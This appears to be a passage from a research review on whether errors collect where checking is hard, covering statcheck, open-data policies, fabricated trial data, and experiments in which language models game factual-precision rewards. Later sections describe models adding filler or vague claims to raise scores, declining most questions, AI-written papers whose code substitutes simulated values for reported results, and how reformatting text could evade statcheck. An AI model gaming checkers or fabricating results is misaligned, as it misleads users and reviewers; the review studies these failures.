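| Journal with the policy | Articles checked, including comparison journal | Average error rate with open data | Average error rate without open data | Articles with open data before policy | Articles with open data after policy |
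|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judgment and Decision Making* | 498 | 10.7% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 87.4% |
| PLOS journals | 4,017 | 13.7% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 55.9% |
| *Psychological Science* | 426 | 12.0% | 9.6% | not counted | 16.9% |

The articles with open data had slightly higher average error rates in all three studies. But the team found no consistent difference in either direction in its regressions, so the averages do not show that sharing data leads to mistakes.

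Nuijten and colleagues also combined the three samples to look for signs that researchers withhold data to hide errors. Articles with a decision error had open data slightly more often (10.3%) than articles without one (8.6%), the opposite of what hiding would produce. Sharing was less common among the 106 articles that reported a result as significant when the recomputed p-value was .06. Seven of them had open data, about two fewer than expected at the usual rate, which is only weak evidence of hiding.

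The studies were large enough to detect a reasonably large effect on consistency errors. They had much less power to detect an effect on decision errors, which are so rare that the team put little trust in its own tests of them. The studies therefore do little to confirm or refute the most striking part of the 2011 result, the seven papers with decision errors.

The policies had a much clearer effect on data sharing. The share of articles with data rose by 79 percentage points at *Judgment and Decision Making* and 51 at PLOS, while it barely changed at the two comparison journals. Some of the increase may have come from researchers who already favored openness choosing those journals, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

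Some authors formally met the requirement to share data without providing their raw data. It was missing from 134 PLOS articles, or 29% of those that promised data. Most of these articles offered only summaries, such as tables of averages, under a standard statement that all "relevant" data was in the paper.

None of this directly contradicts the 2011 finding, because posting data differs from sending it on request. Someone who requests data for a reanalysis is almost certain to look at it closely, and the author knows this. Posted data may never be checked. The review *The academic impact of Open Science* cites work by Coady and colleagues suggesting that researchers rarely reuse shared data to replicate the original study. An author with something to hide might therefore post data without much worry and still ignore a request.

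### Repeating the 2011 study

Claesen and colleagues re-examined whether sharing data on request is linked to errors. They obtained the original data from Wicherts, repeated his team's analysis, and got the same results. They then tried 32 reasonable versions of the analysis of consistency errors, varying choices such as which factors to adjust for. Sharing had a statistically significant link with errors in 24 of them. The result depended mainly on how the analyst estimated uncertainty. The link was significant in all 16 versions that used the Wicherts team's method, but in only 8 of the 16 that used a standard alternative.

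For the replication, Claesen and colleagues used a separate set of requests, which Vanpaemel and colleagues had sent for data from 394 papers published in four other APA journals in 2012. 38% of the authors had shared their data. Claesen and colleagues ran statcheck on the papers, checked everything it flagged by hand, and removed 40 false flags. This left 286 papers with 3,175 significant results of the types in the original study, 197 of which had consistency errors.

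The link was much weaker this time. Papers with shared data had 17% fewer errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% fewer to 31% more. Decision errors appeared in 7 of the 108 papers with shared data (6%) and 14 of the 178 without (8%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 7 of the researchers' 96 versions of the analysis of consistency errors gave a significant result, and none of their 36 tests for decision errors did.

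FORRT's *Willingness to Share Research Data*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2011 study and records it as failed. That is fair for the original estimate, since a 56% reduction lies outside the replication's interval, but the replication does not rule out a smaller reduction. The original study was small, and its interval ran from 10% to 79% fewer errors. A reduction of between 10% and 47% would fit both studies.

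The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 30% fewer errors in papers with shared data. The interval runs from 52% fewer to 2% more. This average probably overstates the difference, because striking first results tend to shrink when others repeat the work. The best guess is that sharing data has a modest link to fewer errors, or no link.

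The samples also differed in ways that could matter. The original papers were mostly laboratory experiments on social behavior, personality, memory and language, while the newer ones covered topics such as emotion, aging and mental illness. Between 2004 and 2012, psychologists became more aware of the case for sharing data, which could have changed who chose to share.

### A result that hung on a few papers

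Claesen and colleagues then asked what Wicherts and colleagues would have found in 2011 if they had used statcheck. They ran the same regression on the program's results for the original papers, without removing false flags. The link changed direction, and papers with shared data had 28% more errors, or 57% more when the program made its usual allowance for one-tailed tests. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

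One reason is that statcheck misses some results. In the 2015 test by Nuijten and colleagues, it found only 67.5% of the results that Wicherts and colleagues had collected by hand. Most of the results it missed were in tables or had an extra number, such as an effect size, printed before the p-value.

The other reason is that the program and the humans disagreed about what counted as an error. Claesen and colleagues repeated the analysis on just the 712 results that both had read. By the human count, sharing went with 54% fewer errors, and by the program's count with about 50% more. The two counts disagreed on 27 results:

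- Seven, all in one paper, had a p-value printed as .000. The program counts this as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero, but the human checkers accepted it.
- Eleven, in two papers, used a legitimate statistical correction that the program does not recognize.
- Nine, in four papers, were one-tailed tests that the program treated as two-tailed.

The human count is more reliable here because the people counting considered the context, so the reversal is poor evidence that authors who share data make more errors. But it shows that the original finding was fragile, since different judgments about a handful of papers reversed it.

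The reversal also matters for automated critics such as statcheck. Because the link changed direction, statcheck's 27 extra flags must have fallen mainly on papers whose authors had shared their data, and at least 20 of those flags were mistaken. In this small sample, rewarding papers for having no flags in statcheck's raw output would have penalized the more open authors for errors they had not made.

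### Escaping an automated checker

Statcheck is one of the few automated critics that researchers have used on a large scale. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings of text containing made-up results. It handled results in strict APA format well but missed many others that a human could easily read. It could not read a result with a semicolon instead of a comma before the p-value, or one with the degrees of freedom in square brackets. It also mistook many unfamiliar statistics for chi-square, a common one, and flagged them as errors.

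When statcheck can't read a result, it leaves the result out of its report. Someone who only counts flags therefore can't distinguish a paper full of unreadable results from a paper with no errors. An author whose reward depended on statcheck could reduce the detection rate, d, to zero by changing the punctuation in the results.

There is no sign that psychologists do this on purpose. Nuijten and colleagues found no systematic difference in error rates between the results the program read and those it missed. But psychologists have had little reason to try, since few have ever had a reward that depended on the program. An AI system trained against it would be rewarded for doing this, and could find out how by chance over many attempts.

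Böschen also points out that statcheck can flag correct results from careful authors. Researchers who run many tests on the same data should adjust for the greater chance of a false positive. If they adjust the p-value, it no longer matches the test statistic and statcheck may flag it, whereas the unadjusted result would pass. This probably affects few papers, because only 0.3% of the 30,717 articles that Nuijten and colleagues searched in 2015 mentioned Bonferroni, the best-known adjustment.

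Despite its faults, Statcheck seems to reduce the errors it can detect. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two psychology journals that adopted it in peer review with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles. Consistency errors fell steeply where editors used it, and none of the open-data policies produced as large a change. Checking directly for errors appears to work better than relying on openness to prevent them, at least for errors this simple. But an author can pass the check by making the three numbers agree, even if the corrected result is wrong.

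### Errors that withholding data cannot hide

A more basic limitation of every study so far is that it measures consistency errors, which are visible in the printed paper even when the data are withheld. The researchers used these errors as a stand-in for ones they could not see, such as a mislabeled variable or an analysis that drops inconvenient participants. The stand-in is useful only if authors who make more visible errors also make more hidden ones.

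There are reasons to doubt that they do. In *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints*, van Aert, Nuijten and colleagues (2023) compared 533 preprints about COVID-19 with 533 similar preprints on other subjects. Between 9% and 10% of the statistics were inconsistent, with no difference between the groups. But an earlier study they cite rated only 41% of COVID-19 articles as high in methodological quality, compared with 73% of other articles from the same journals. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that research can differ greatly in quality without differing in its rate of consistency errors.

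Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, found something similar. They compared 92 papers that reported removing extreme values, which can make a nonsignificant result significant, with 61 papers that reported removing nothing. The two groups had similar rates of consistency errors. However, in 41% of the papers that reported no removals, the degrees of freedom did not match the stated number of participants. Some of those researchers had probably left people out without reporting it, which makes the comparison less reliable.

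An author who mistypes a number usually doesn't know it, and so has no reason to withhold data because of it. Someone who deliberately rounds .06 down to .05 has a motive to hide the data, so decision errors like this one are a better test of whether researchers withhold data to conceal errors. But the studies had the least statistical power to examine decision errors.

More recent research has examined whether other people can obtain the same results, rather than misprinted p-values. Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, found that results were easier to reproduce when they came from journals that require data sharing. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* summarizes the main figures. Only 24% of the 600 papers studied had available data. Analysts precisely reproduced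 75% of the results when the authors had supplied both data and code, compared with 11% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original source.

The drop from 75% to 11% shows how much harder checking becomes without the authors' files. It is evidence about the detection rate d, not about the error rate e, so it does not prove that less open authors make more mistakes. Rebuilding a dataset can fail because the paper leaves out a step or the analyst misunderstands one, even if the published result is correct. According to the Stirling summary, a lack of shared data does not mean that a finding is wrong.

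A second large project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), tested whether published results survive reasonable changes to the analysis. About 72% of the significant results remained significant and pointed in the same direction, and robustness did not correlate with data availability. This agrees with the weak link in the psychology replication. But reanalysis requires data, so the project could not include papers whose data nobody could get, which are the most important ones for this question.

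### Would a no-flag reward make authors withhold data?

All of these studies test whether authors who make more errors also withhold more data. None of them changed what authors gained when no errors were flagged in their work, so even a perfect measure of hidden errors would not show whether that gain leads authors to withhold data.

A no-flag reward could greatly reduce data sharing without creating any link between sharing and errors, because even careful authors can gain from withholding data. If careful and careless authors stopped sharing at the same rate, a study like the one in 2011 would find no difference in errors between those who shared and those who didn't, even though all of the research had become harder to check. The weak link between withholding data and errors found in psychology is therefore poor evidence that such a reward would be safe.

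The journal policies are more relevant to the question because they changed the terms authors faced. Sharing at PLOS rose from 4.5% to 55.9% of articles once the publisher required it, whereas authors with and without decision errors shared at nearly the same rate. Whether researchers release their data seems to depend much more on journal requirements than on how many mistakes they have made. If so, a reward that put researchers who share at a disadvantage could plausibly reduce sharing just as quickly, although the policies in these studies only increased it.

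## Do errors in human research collect where checking is hard?

Anyone can find a consistency error in the printed paper, so these errors are weak evidence about whether mistakes collect where critics can't look. A better test is to examine the data that readers don't normally see. Editors at two biomedical journals have done this, and economists have studied what happened when journals made authors publish their data.

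The share of papers in which critics find an error is roughly the error rate, e, times the detection rate, d. If critics find errors in 40% of one group of papers and 2% of another, the first group may contain more errors, or it may only be easier to check.

### False data in anaesthesia trials

The clearest example comes from the medical journal *Anaesthesia*. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 of them. For the other 373, he had only the manuscript, which mostly gives averages, and documents such as the trial's registered protocol. He counted data as false if they were impossible, miscalculated, copied from another paper or duplicated within the spreadsheet,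 whether or not the authors knew. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have to retract it.

Carlisle found false data in 44% of the trials with spreadsheets and 2% of those without. He classed 26% of the trials with spreadsheets as zombies, and 1% of those without.

Part of this gap could reflect how he chose the trials. At first, he asked for spreadsheets only when something looked wrong, such as an implausible result or text copied from another paper, and suspicious trials probably contain more false data. But only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets date from that period. From March 2019, the journal routinely asked for spreadsheets for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

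It is fairer to compare trials from the same seven countries before and after that policy change. The counts below come from Carlisle's breakdown by country, which includes two more false trials in total than his text does.

| Trials from the seven countries | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 184 | 126 |
| With a spreadsheet | 13 (7%) | 108 (86%) |
| With false data found | 12 (7%) | 50 (40%) |

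The true rate of false data is unlikely to have risen sixfold just as the journal began asking for spreadsheets. If the rate stayed the same, the journal had previously been catching about one in six trials with false data. A constant rate is consistent with Carlisle's regression, in which the date of submission made no detectable difference once he accounted for whether a trial had a spreadsheet.

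Asking for data only when a trial looked suspicious failed because most of the false trials did not look suspicious. Carlisle had a statistical screen for treatment groups whose average age, height and other traits were too alike or too different to be due to chance. At the threshold the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used, 84% of the trials with false data would have passed.

*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 trials from the later period and found 35 that would have warranted retraction, all among the 138 trials with spreadsheets. At the same rate, the other 71 trials would have included about 18 more. The real number could be much lower, since most of those 71 came from countries where the journal did not routinely ask for data, but nobody can tell from the manuscripts. Each of the 35 trials took place at a single hospital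 or center, and they tended to have slightly fewer authors, but they otherwise looked much like the rest. A standard assessment of reported methods rated 34% of these 35 trials as high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with milder problems.

None of this shows how common false data are in medicine. *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020) calls the 153 trials a biased sample and notes that no second person independently rated them. It also argues that Carlisle caught mainly crude fabrication, such as blocks of numbers pasted down a column, and that more skillful manipulators would have left no signs in the spreadsheet.

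Carlisle missed some crude cases too. In one trial, he did not notice repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another, which the journal had already published, he found the copied segments only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet. Having the data raises d, but not close to 100%.

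How much critics find also depends on their skill. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the large reanalysis project described earlier, teams with more coding experience found that fewer results survived reasonable changes to the analysis. Experienced teams were probably better at finding problems. They are less likely to have picked weaker papers, since the less experienced teams more often chose a paper because they doubted it.

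### When an editor asks because of suspicion

*No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) describes a similar effort at the journal *Molecular Brain*. Miyakawa, the editor-in-chief, handled 180 manuscripts and requested the raw data for 41 of them before sending them to reviewers. The requests were usually for uncropped images from laboratory tests and the measurements behind each graph.

Researchers withdrew 21 of the 41 papers without providing any data. Miyakawa rejected 19 of the remaining 20 because the data were insufficient. In seven of those, the raw data did not match the results in the paper, and in two, the images showed signs of duplication or inappropriate cutting and pasting. The remaining paper went on to review, and the journal accepted it.

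A withdrawal is weaker evidence than a false spreadsheet because the editor never learns the reason for it. Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed, but he also says that authors may not have wanted to gather and upload the files, or may have preferred a journal that didn't require them. Some may have wanted to avoid other requests in the same letter, which were for exact p-values and, where necessary, corrections for running many tests.

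Miyakawa also chose these papers because their results looked "too beautiful to be true", with very large effects or implausibly little variation, so the high failure rate can't be applied to the other 139 manuscripts. Those manuscripts could still contain fabricated data, because a careful fabricator would invent results that looked ordinary.

Authors have responded much more readily to routine requests. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that when *Anaesthesia* asked for data from nearly every randomized trial it sent to reviewers over nine months in 2023 and 2024, 59 of 68 sets of authors supplied patient-level data and only one withdrew. Clinical trials differ from laboratory neuroscience, where the raw data are often images, but the result suggests that asking for data does not by itself drive away half of all authors. Much of the failure rate at *Molecular Brain*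 is probably due to which papers Miyakawa singled out.

### Where the rejected papers go

A paper that fails a data check can still be published. Of the 40 papers that authors withdrew or Miyakawa rejected, 14 later appeared in other journals. Twelve of those were in journals that required or recommended that authors share their data on request, so Miyakawa's team asked for the data behind one figure. Ten groups did not reply, one refused, and one sent data for one sample per condition instead of six.

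Carlisle found that about a third of the trials with false data were later published. *Anaesthesia* published only three of them, two after the authors had corrected errors he considered minor and unintentional. The other 21 were published elsewhere.

Differences in checking can change where errors end up as well as how likely they are to be found. If some journals check data and others don't, false papers rejected by the first kind can end up in the second. The less strict journals then contain more errors but show few signs of them. This can happen without any author changing how they do research, as can the spread of closed papers under a no-flag reward.

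The evidence covers two journals and a few dozen papers. Neither editor reported how many of the other journals had looked at the data, so some of these papers may have failed a check at one journal and then passed one at another. Editors also can't easily warn one another because, as Carlisle notes, confidentiality rules prevent them from sharing details of suspicious submissions.

### Mandatory data sharing in economics

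If weak results survive because their data are hidden, requiring authors to publish their data should reduce the number of weak results. Economics is a good field for testing this because its leading journals introduced such rules in different years. The main concern there is *p-hacking*, in which researchers choose or report analyses in a way that makes results statistically significant. Anyone with the data and code can try other analyses and see whether the result holds up.

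Two research teams have reached different conclusions about mandatory data sharing. Askarov, Doucouli and colleagues (2023), in *The Significance of Data-Sharing Policy*, used 20,121 estimates from 24 journals to compare journals that adopted mandatory sharing with journals that had not, before and after the change. They found that the policies reduced reported statistical significance and the size of the underlying test statistics, by an amount they call large. They also found suggestive evidence of a fall in excess significance, which is the number of significant results beyond what one would expect without selective publication.

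Brodeur, Cook and Neisser (2024), in *p-Hacking, Data type and Data-Sharing Policy*, found no reduction in p-hacking or publication bias from data sharing. They collected 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 articles and looked for bunching around the threshold for statistical significance. Without manipulation, results just above the threshold should be about as common as results just below it, so an excess just above it is a sign of p-hacking. The excess was no smaller in articles that shared full data and code. In the 2022 version of the paper, they could rule out a reduction of more than 7.8%. They also found no reduction when they isolated the additional sharing caused by data-sharing policies.

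The two results conflict less than they seem, because the teams measured different things. Hinz and Zigova (2025), in *Replications and Research Data*, interpret the first study as finding a reduction only in extreme test statistics. If a policy lowered the test statistic of a typical strong result from 6 to 4, the average would fall noticeably. The bunching test would not detect this, because it covers only results near the 1.96 threshold, between 1.46 and 2.46 at its widest. Data sharing may therefore have reduced exaggerated results without affecting borderline ones.

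The samples also differ. Brodeur and colleagues included only articles that used one of four methods for estimating cause and effect, and these articles may be less prone to exaggeration than the rest of economics. They also suggest that a sharing policy might lead authors to think a journal welcomes statistically insignificant results. Average significance could then fall because the journal received different papers, even if no researcher changed how they did their research.

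Brodeur and colleagues also compared articles by how hard their data were to obtain. Only 13% of articles using administrative data, such as tax and court records, came with full data and code, compared with 55% of articles whose authors had collected their own data. The articles using administrative data should have shown more bunching if authors p-hack more when nobody can check, but they did not. This is one of the more direct tests of whether errors collect where checking is hard, though the researchers treat it as exploratory because authors who choose different data may also differ in other ways.

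One reason may be that in economics even open data rarely get checked. Several years after a data policy began, about 40% of articles still lacked full data and code, and few people used the files that did exist to repeat a study. Hinz and Zigova estimate that a data policy leads to about one extra replicated article per journal every five years, and almost seven at the top five journals. The policies gave critics the materials but little incentive to use them. An author at an ordinary journal could publish every file and still expect nobody to open them, so the policies may hardly have changed the detection rate.

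### Jargon in papers retracted for fraud

Authors can also make a claim harder to check by how they write. Studies of company reports had suggested that firms with something to hide use more complex language, and in 2016 Markowitz and Hancock tested whether fraudulent scientists do the same. They found 253 life science papers from 1973 to 2013 that journals had retracted for fraudulent data, according to Chemistry World's *Study reveals possible link between obfuscation and massaged data in retracted papers*. They compared these with 253 unretracted papers, from the same journal and year where possible, according to Science News' *Analysis gives a glimpse of the extraordinary language of lying*. They then combined measures such as readability and jargon into an "obfuscation index".

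The fraudulent papers scored higher on the index, but the difference in jargon was small. ScienceAlert quotes Markowitz as putting the difference at about 60 extra jargon-like words per paper, or 1.5%. Sixty words is 1.5% of a 4,000-word paper, so the percentage is probably a share of all the words in the paper. That would be one extra jargon word in every 67, which few readers would notice. The researchers warned that using the index to flag papers automatically could do more harm than good.

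The study can't show that obscure writing helps fraud escape, because every fraudulent paper in it had been caught. If jargon protects fraud, the most obscure fraudulent papers are still in the literature, some perhaps in the comparison group, and the study understates the difference in obscurity between fraudulent and honest papers. If jargon makes readers suspicious, the study overstates that difference. People who fabricate data may also just be worse writers.

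Jargon is also a poor measure of vagueness. A technical term can make a claim more precise and easier to test, and a vague claim may contain no jargon. Vague claims matter more under a no-flag reward, and an index of jargon and readability would largely miss them.

### What authors release when something depends on it

Many papers say that their data are available on request. The review *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that Gabelica and colleagues asked for the data behind 1,792 such papers. Researchers supplied usable data for only 6.9% of the papers and refused or did not reply for the rest. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, researchers obtained data for 4 of 130 published trials (3%), and for none of the five with a promise to share data on request.

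These figures measure how hard published work is to check, not how many errors it contains. A promise to share data is also weak evidence of honesty. Among the trials that Bramley and colleagues studied, 10 of the 35 that warranted retraction reported that their data were open or available on request, compared with 24 of the other 174. The numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers who ran bad trials were at least as willing to make that promise.

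Authors share data far more often when a journal asks before deciding whether to publish. In Bramley's study, 87% of authors supplied their data, even though most of their manuscripts had not mentioned sharing it. Bramley suggests that incentives explain the difference, since authors no longer have a reason to cooperate once their paper is in print. Some of the gap has other causes, because researchers lose files over time and a private request from an editor is less exposing than one from a stranger. But a difference between 87% and 3% for the same kind of study is hard to explain unless incentives play a large part.

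A no-flag reward would do harm by leading authors to release less, so that more errors go unnoticed. The change of policy at *Anaesthesia* is strong evidence that errors go unnoticed when authors release less. The evidence that the reward would make authors release less is more indirect, because the incentive in Bramley's study encouraged release. The economics policies also encouraged openness, and they give mixed evidence on whether openness makes research more accurate. The link between jargon and fraud is only a correlation.

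Bramley's study also offers weak evidence that expecting a check reduces errors. After the journal asked for data, but before it had reported any problems, authors said they had found mistakes in their own manuscripts for six of the 68 trials (9%). There was no comparison group, so some might have found the mistakes anyway. If the request did prompt them to look, a reward that discouraged authors from releasing data would prevent these corrections, raising both the error rate and the share of errors that go undetected.

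## Do AI systems turn vague or evasive when only caught errors cost them?

Human researchers respond to many incentives at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one reward. With a language model, a developer can set the reward and compare the model's behavior before and after training. In the experiments closest to a reward for not being flagged, a model answers mostly factual questions, such as who a person is, and gets a higher reward when an automatic checker accepts its claims. Nobody in these studies rewarded a model for research that survived scrutiny, so the evidence is indirect.

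### Factual precision

Researchers often score the accuracy of a long answer by its *factual precision*, the share of its claims that evidence supports. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact. A second model searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports 15 of an answer's 20 claims, its precision is 75%. Two widely used programs for this are FActScore, designed for biographies, and VeriScore, which covers more topics and counts only verifiable claims.

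Programs that score factual precision count a claim against the answer when they find no evidence for it, whereas a no-flag reward would let the claim pass. Training on factual precision therefore gives a model little reason to make specific claims that nobody can check. Such training can show whether a model retreats to claims that are safe because they contain very little information.

A no-flag reward also requires every claim in an answer to go unflagged, while factual precision measures the share of claims that are correct. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of drawing a flag. An answer with one claim has a 95% chance of going unflagged, but an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance, even though their expected precision is the same. A no-flag reward would therefore push a model harder than factual precision does toward making fewer claims.

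### Raising the score without adding knowledge

A language model can easily score high on factual precision with little knowledge of its subject. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to write biographies in deliberately bad styles. One style was to list facts that would be true of almost anyone. The other was to repeat a safe fact in different words, for example that the footballer Adil Rami is a professional football player, belongs to a football squad and plays in a football league.

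Mistral-7B, one of the models, had a FActScore of 54% with ordinary biographies, 83% with vague ones and 78% with repetitive ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82% with vague biographies, far above Mistral-7B's score with ordinary ones. The gains were smaller on subjects where ordinary answers already scored about 80%.

Padding could also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported facts false, and then added vague or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the biographies with planted errors scored higher than those without.

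Their remedy, Core, removes uninformative claims before the checker counts them. It starts with a list of statements true of nearly any subject, such as that the person exists and breathes. A model estimates the probability of each claim given that list, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a 99% probability has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a 1% probability about 4.6. Core then keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from the list or from another claim in the set. This cut the score of Mistral's vague biographies from 83% to 36% and that of its repetitive ones from 78% to 22%, while its ordinary biographies lost only about four points.

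The experiment shows that factual precision favors vague and repetitive text. But the researchers taught the models to write this way, so a model trained on the score might not develop these styles by itself.

### Training a model on factual precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did train a model on such a score. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and reinforcement learning in which the model writes four answers to each question and training favors those that score above the group's average. Their reward for an answer has three parts:

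reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

Here T is the number of claims that VeriScore finds in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that have support. W is 1 if a language model judge picks the answer over a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail with weight λ, and the third rewards relevance with weight μ.

The team added the second and third parts because models had learned to exploit simpler rewards. They report in their paper's introduction that a model trained only on factuality learned to write much shorter answers, since it is easier to state one correct fact than 50. Rewarding detail as well led to *filler claims*, true statements that do not address the question but raise a factuality score. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details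 of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
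|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

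These results don't show the shortening that the introduction describes. With the precision part alone, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One likely reason is the 1 in the denominator, which the team added to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with one claim, which is correct, scores 1/2, while an answer with 50 claims, all correct, scores 50/51, so even the precision part rewards longer answers.

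If a new claim has a probability q of finding support, adding it changes the expected value of the first part from F/(T + 1) to (F + q)/(T + 2). This is an increase whenever q is greater than F/(T + 1), the value before the claim was added. A filler claim that the model is sure of therefore always raises the expected value, while a relevant but uncertain claim may not.

The win rates suggest that the model learned to add filler. Adding the detail part raised precision and the number of supported claims, but the judge preferred the answers less often, with the win rate falling from 43.5% to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. They did not count these statements, and no humans rated the answers, so the evidence that filler caused the decline is incomplete.

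The relevance part largely solved the problem, raising the win rate to 54.4% while lowering precision by less than two points. But the win rate fell below 50% again when detail counted for ten times as much, so the relevance part works only if it is large enough compared with the rest.

The project did measure a loss of detail at an earlier stage. Before the reinforcement learning, the untrained model wrote ten answers to each question, and the team trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by about a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5. This step selected for precision without the 1 in the denominator, and it had the effect the introduction describes. The same training also taught the model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which may have caused some of the loss.

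In another version, the team trained the model on pairs of answers that differed in precision. They used only pairs of similar length, because more accurate answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to be brief. Precision reached 67.8%, and the answers contained slightly more supported claims than the untrained model's. But the win rate fell to 37.8%, so preventing the model from shortening its answers was not enough to keep them useful.

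### An attempt to reproduce these results

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more accurate, including the one from Chen and colleagues. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They also applied every method to the same Llama model and compared the results on four common sets of questions. No method substantially improved on the original model. Only two gains were significant. Chen and colleagues' method produced a small one on biographies, and another method produced one because the model gave one-word answers.

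Amatya and colleagues counted filler directly by having a language model judge whether each supported claim was relevant. Of the biographies written by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, 36% contained at least one filler claim, and biographies with more filler earned a higher reward.

This confirms that the reward gives credit for filler, but there is little sign that training produced the filler. The figure for the other methods that gave long answers was at least as high, up to 46%. The untrained model's biographies had an average of 1.4 supported claims that the relevance filter removed, compared with 1.1 after training on the reward. For general instructions, the averages were 4.0 before training and 4.4 after. These numbers are probably too high, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals in an audit.

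The reproduction ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely moved, and precision on biographies rose by one point, compared with 21 points in the original. The model had hardly begun to optimize the reward, so the experiment can't show what it would do if it were optimized harder. The result is also weak evidence against the gains Chen and colleagues published.

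### Declining to answer

The clearest case of a model avoiding risk comes from KnowRL, a method that trains a model on short factual questions. The main part of its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below two-thirds.

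In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the questions. In the fifth, which had both a preparatory training stage and a lower learning rate, it declined only 0.2%. The reward was essentially the same in all five, so whether a model takes the safe option of declining can depend as much on the details of training as on the incentive.

The model that KnowRL's developers released also often declines to answer hard questions. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The share it declined rose from 10% before training to 93% after. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because that figure counts only the questions it answered.

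Declining to answer was reasonable here, since the model's wrong answers fell from about 440 of the 500 questions to 33, and a user is better off with no answer than with a false one. But the model also gave fewer correct answers in this test than before, although the accuracy score alone would suggest that it had learned more facts.

Rewarding a system whenever critics flag nothing would favor declining to answer even more strongly. An empty output gives critics nothing to flag, so it would earn as much as a correct answer and more, on average, than an attempt that might be flagged. A developer could require an answer, but the safest answer would then say very little.

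Some very short answers result from earlier training rather than reinforcement learning. FAITH, the method that produced one-word answers, cut the average biography from 274 words to three, but its answers were already that short before reinforcement learning began because the model had first trained on short answers to quiz-style questions. FAITH's answers still had the highest precision of any method on biographies, although they averaged only 0.4 supported claims each.

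The checker's own mistakes may also encourage caution. Among claims on which both annotators agreed in the human audit, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search can't find evidence for it, so training on these labels rewards a model for choosing well-known facts over obscure ones. A no-flag reward would instead encourage obscure claims.

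### Mismatches between AI-written papers and their code

A research paper can avoid being flagged in more ways than a short biography can, because much of its evidence is in code and records that a reviewer may never open. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, measured how often AI reviewers miss problems in that evidence. Their program, FabScore, lists every numerical result in a paper. A coding agent then reads the paper's code, runs it where necessary and decides whether each result holds up.

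The team uses "fabrication" for any mismatch between a paper and its code, or between a reported number and the one the code produces, so the term includes ordinary bugs. But the most common mismatch was a simulated or fixed value in place of part of the experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, while its code started from 0.85 and added random noise.

FabScore checked 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers. It confirmed half of them, found 21% to be fabrications and could not verify the other 29%. Human experts reviewed 144 of the reported fabrications and agreed with 142, but nobody measured how many fabrications FabScore missed.

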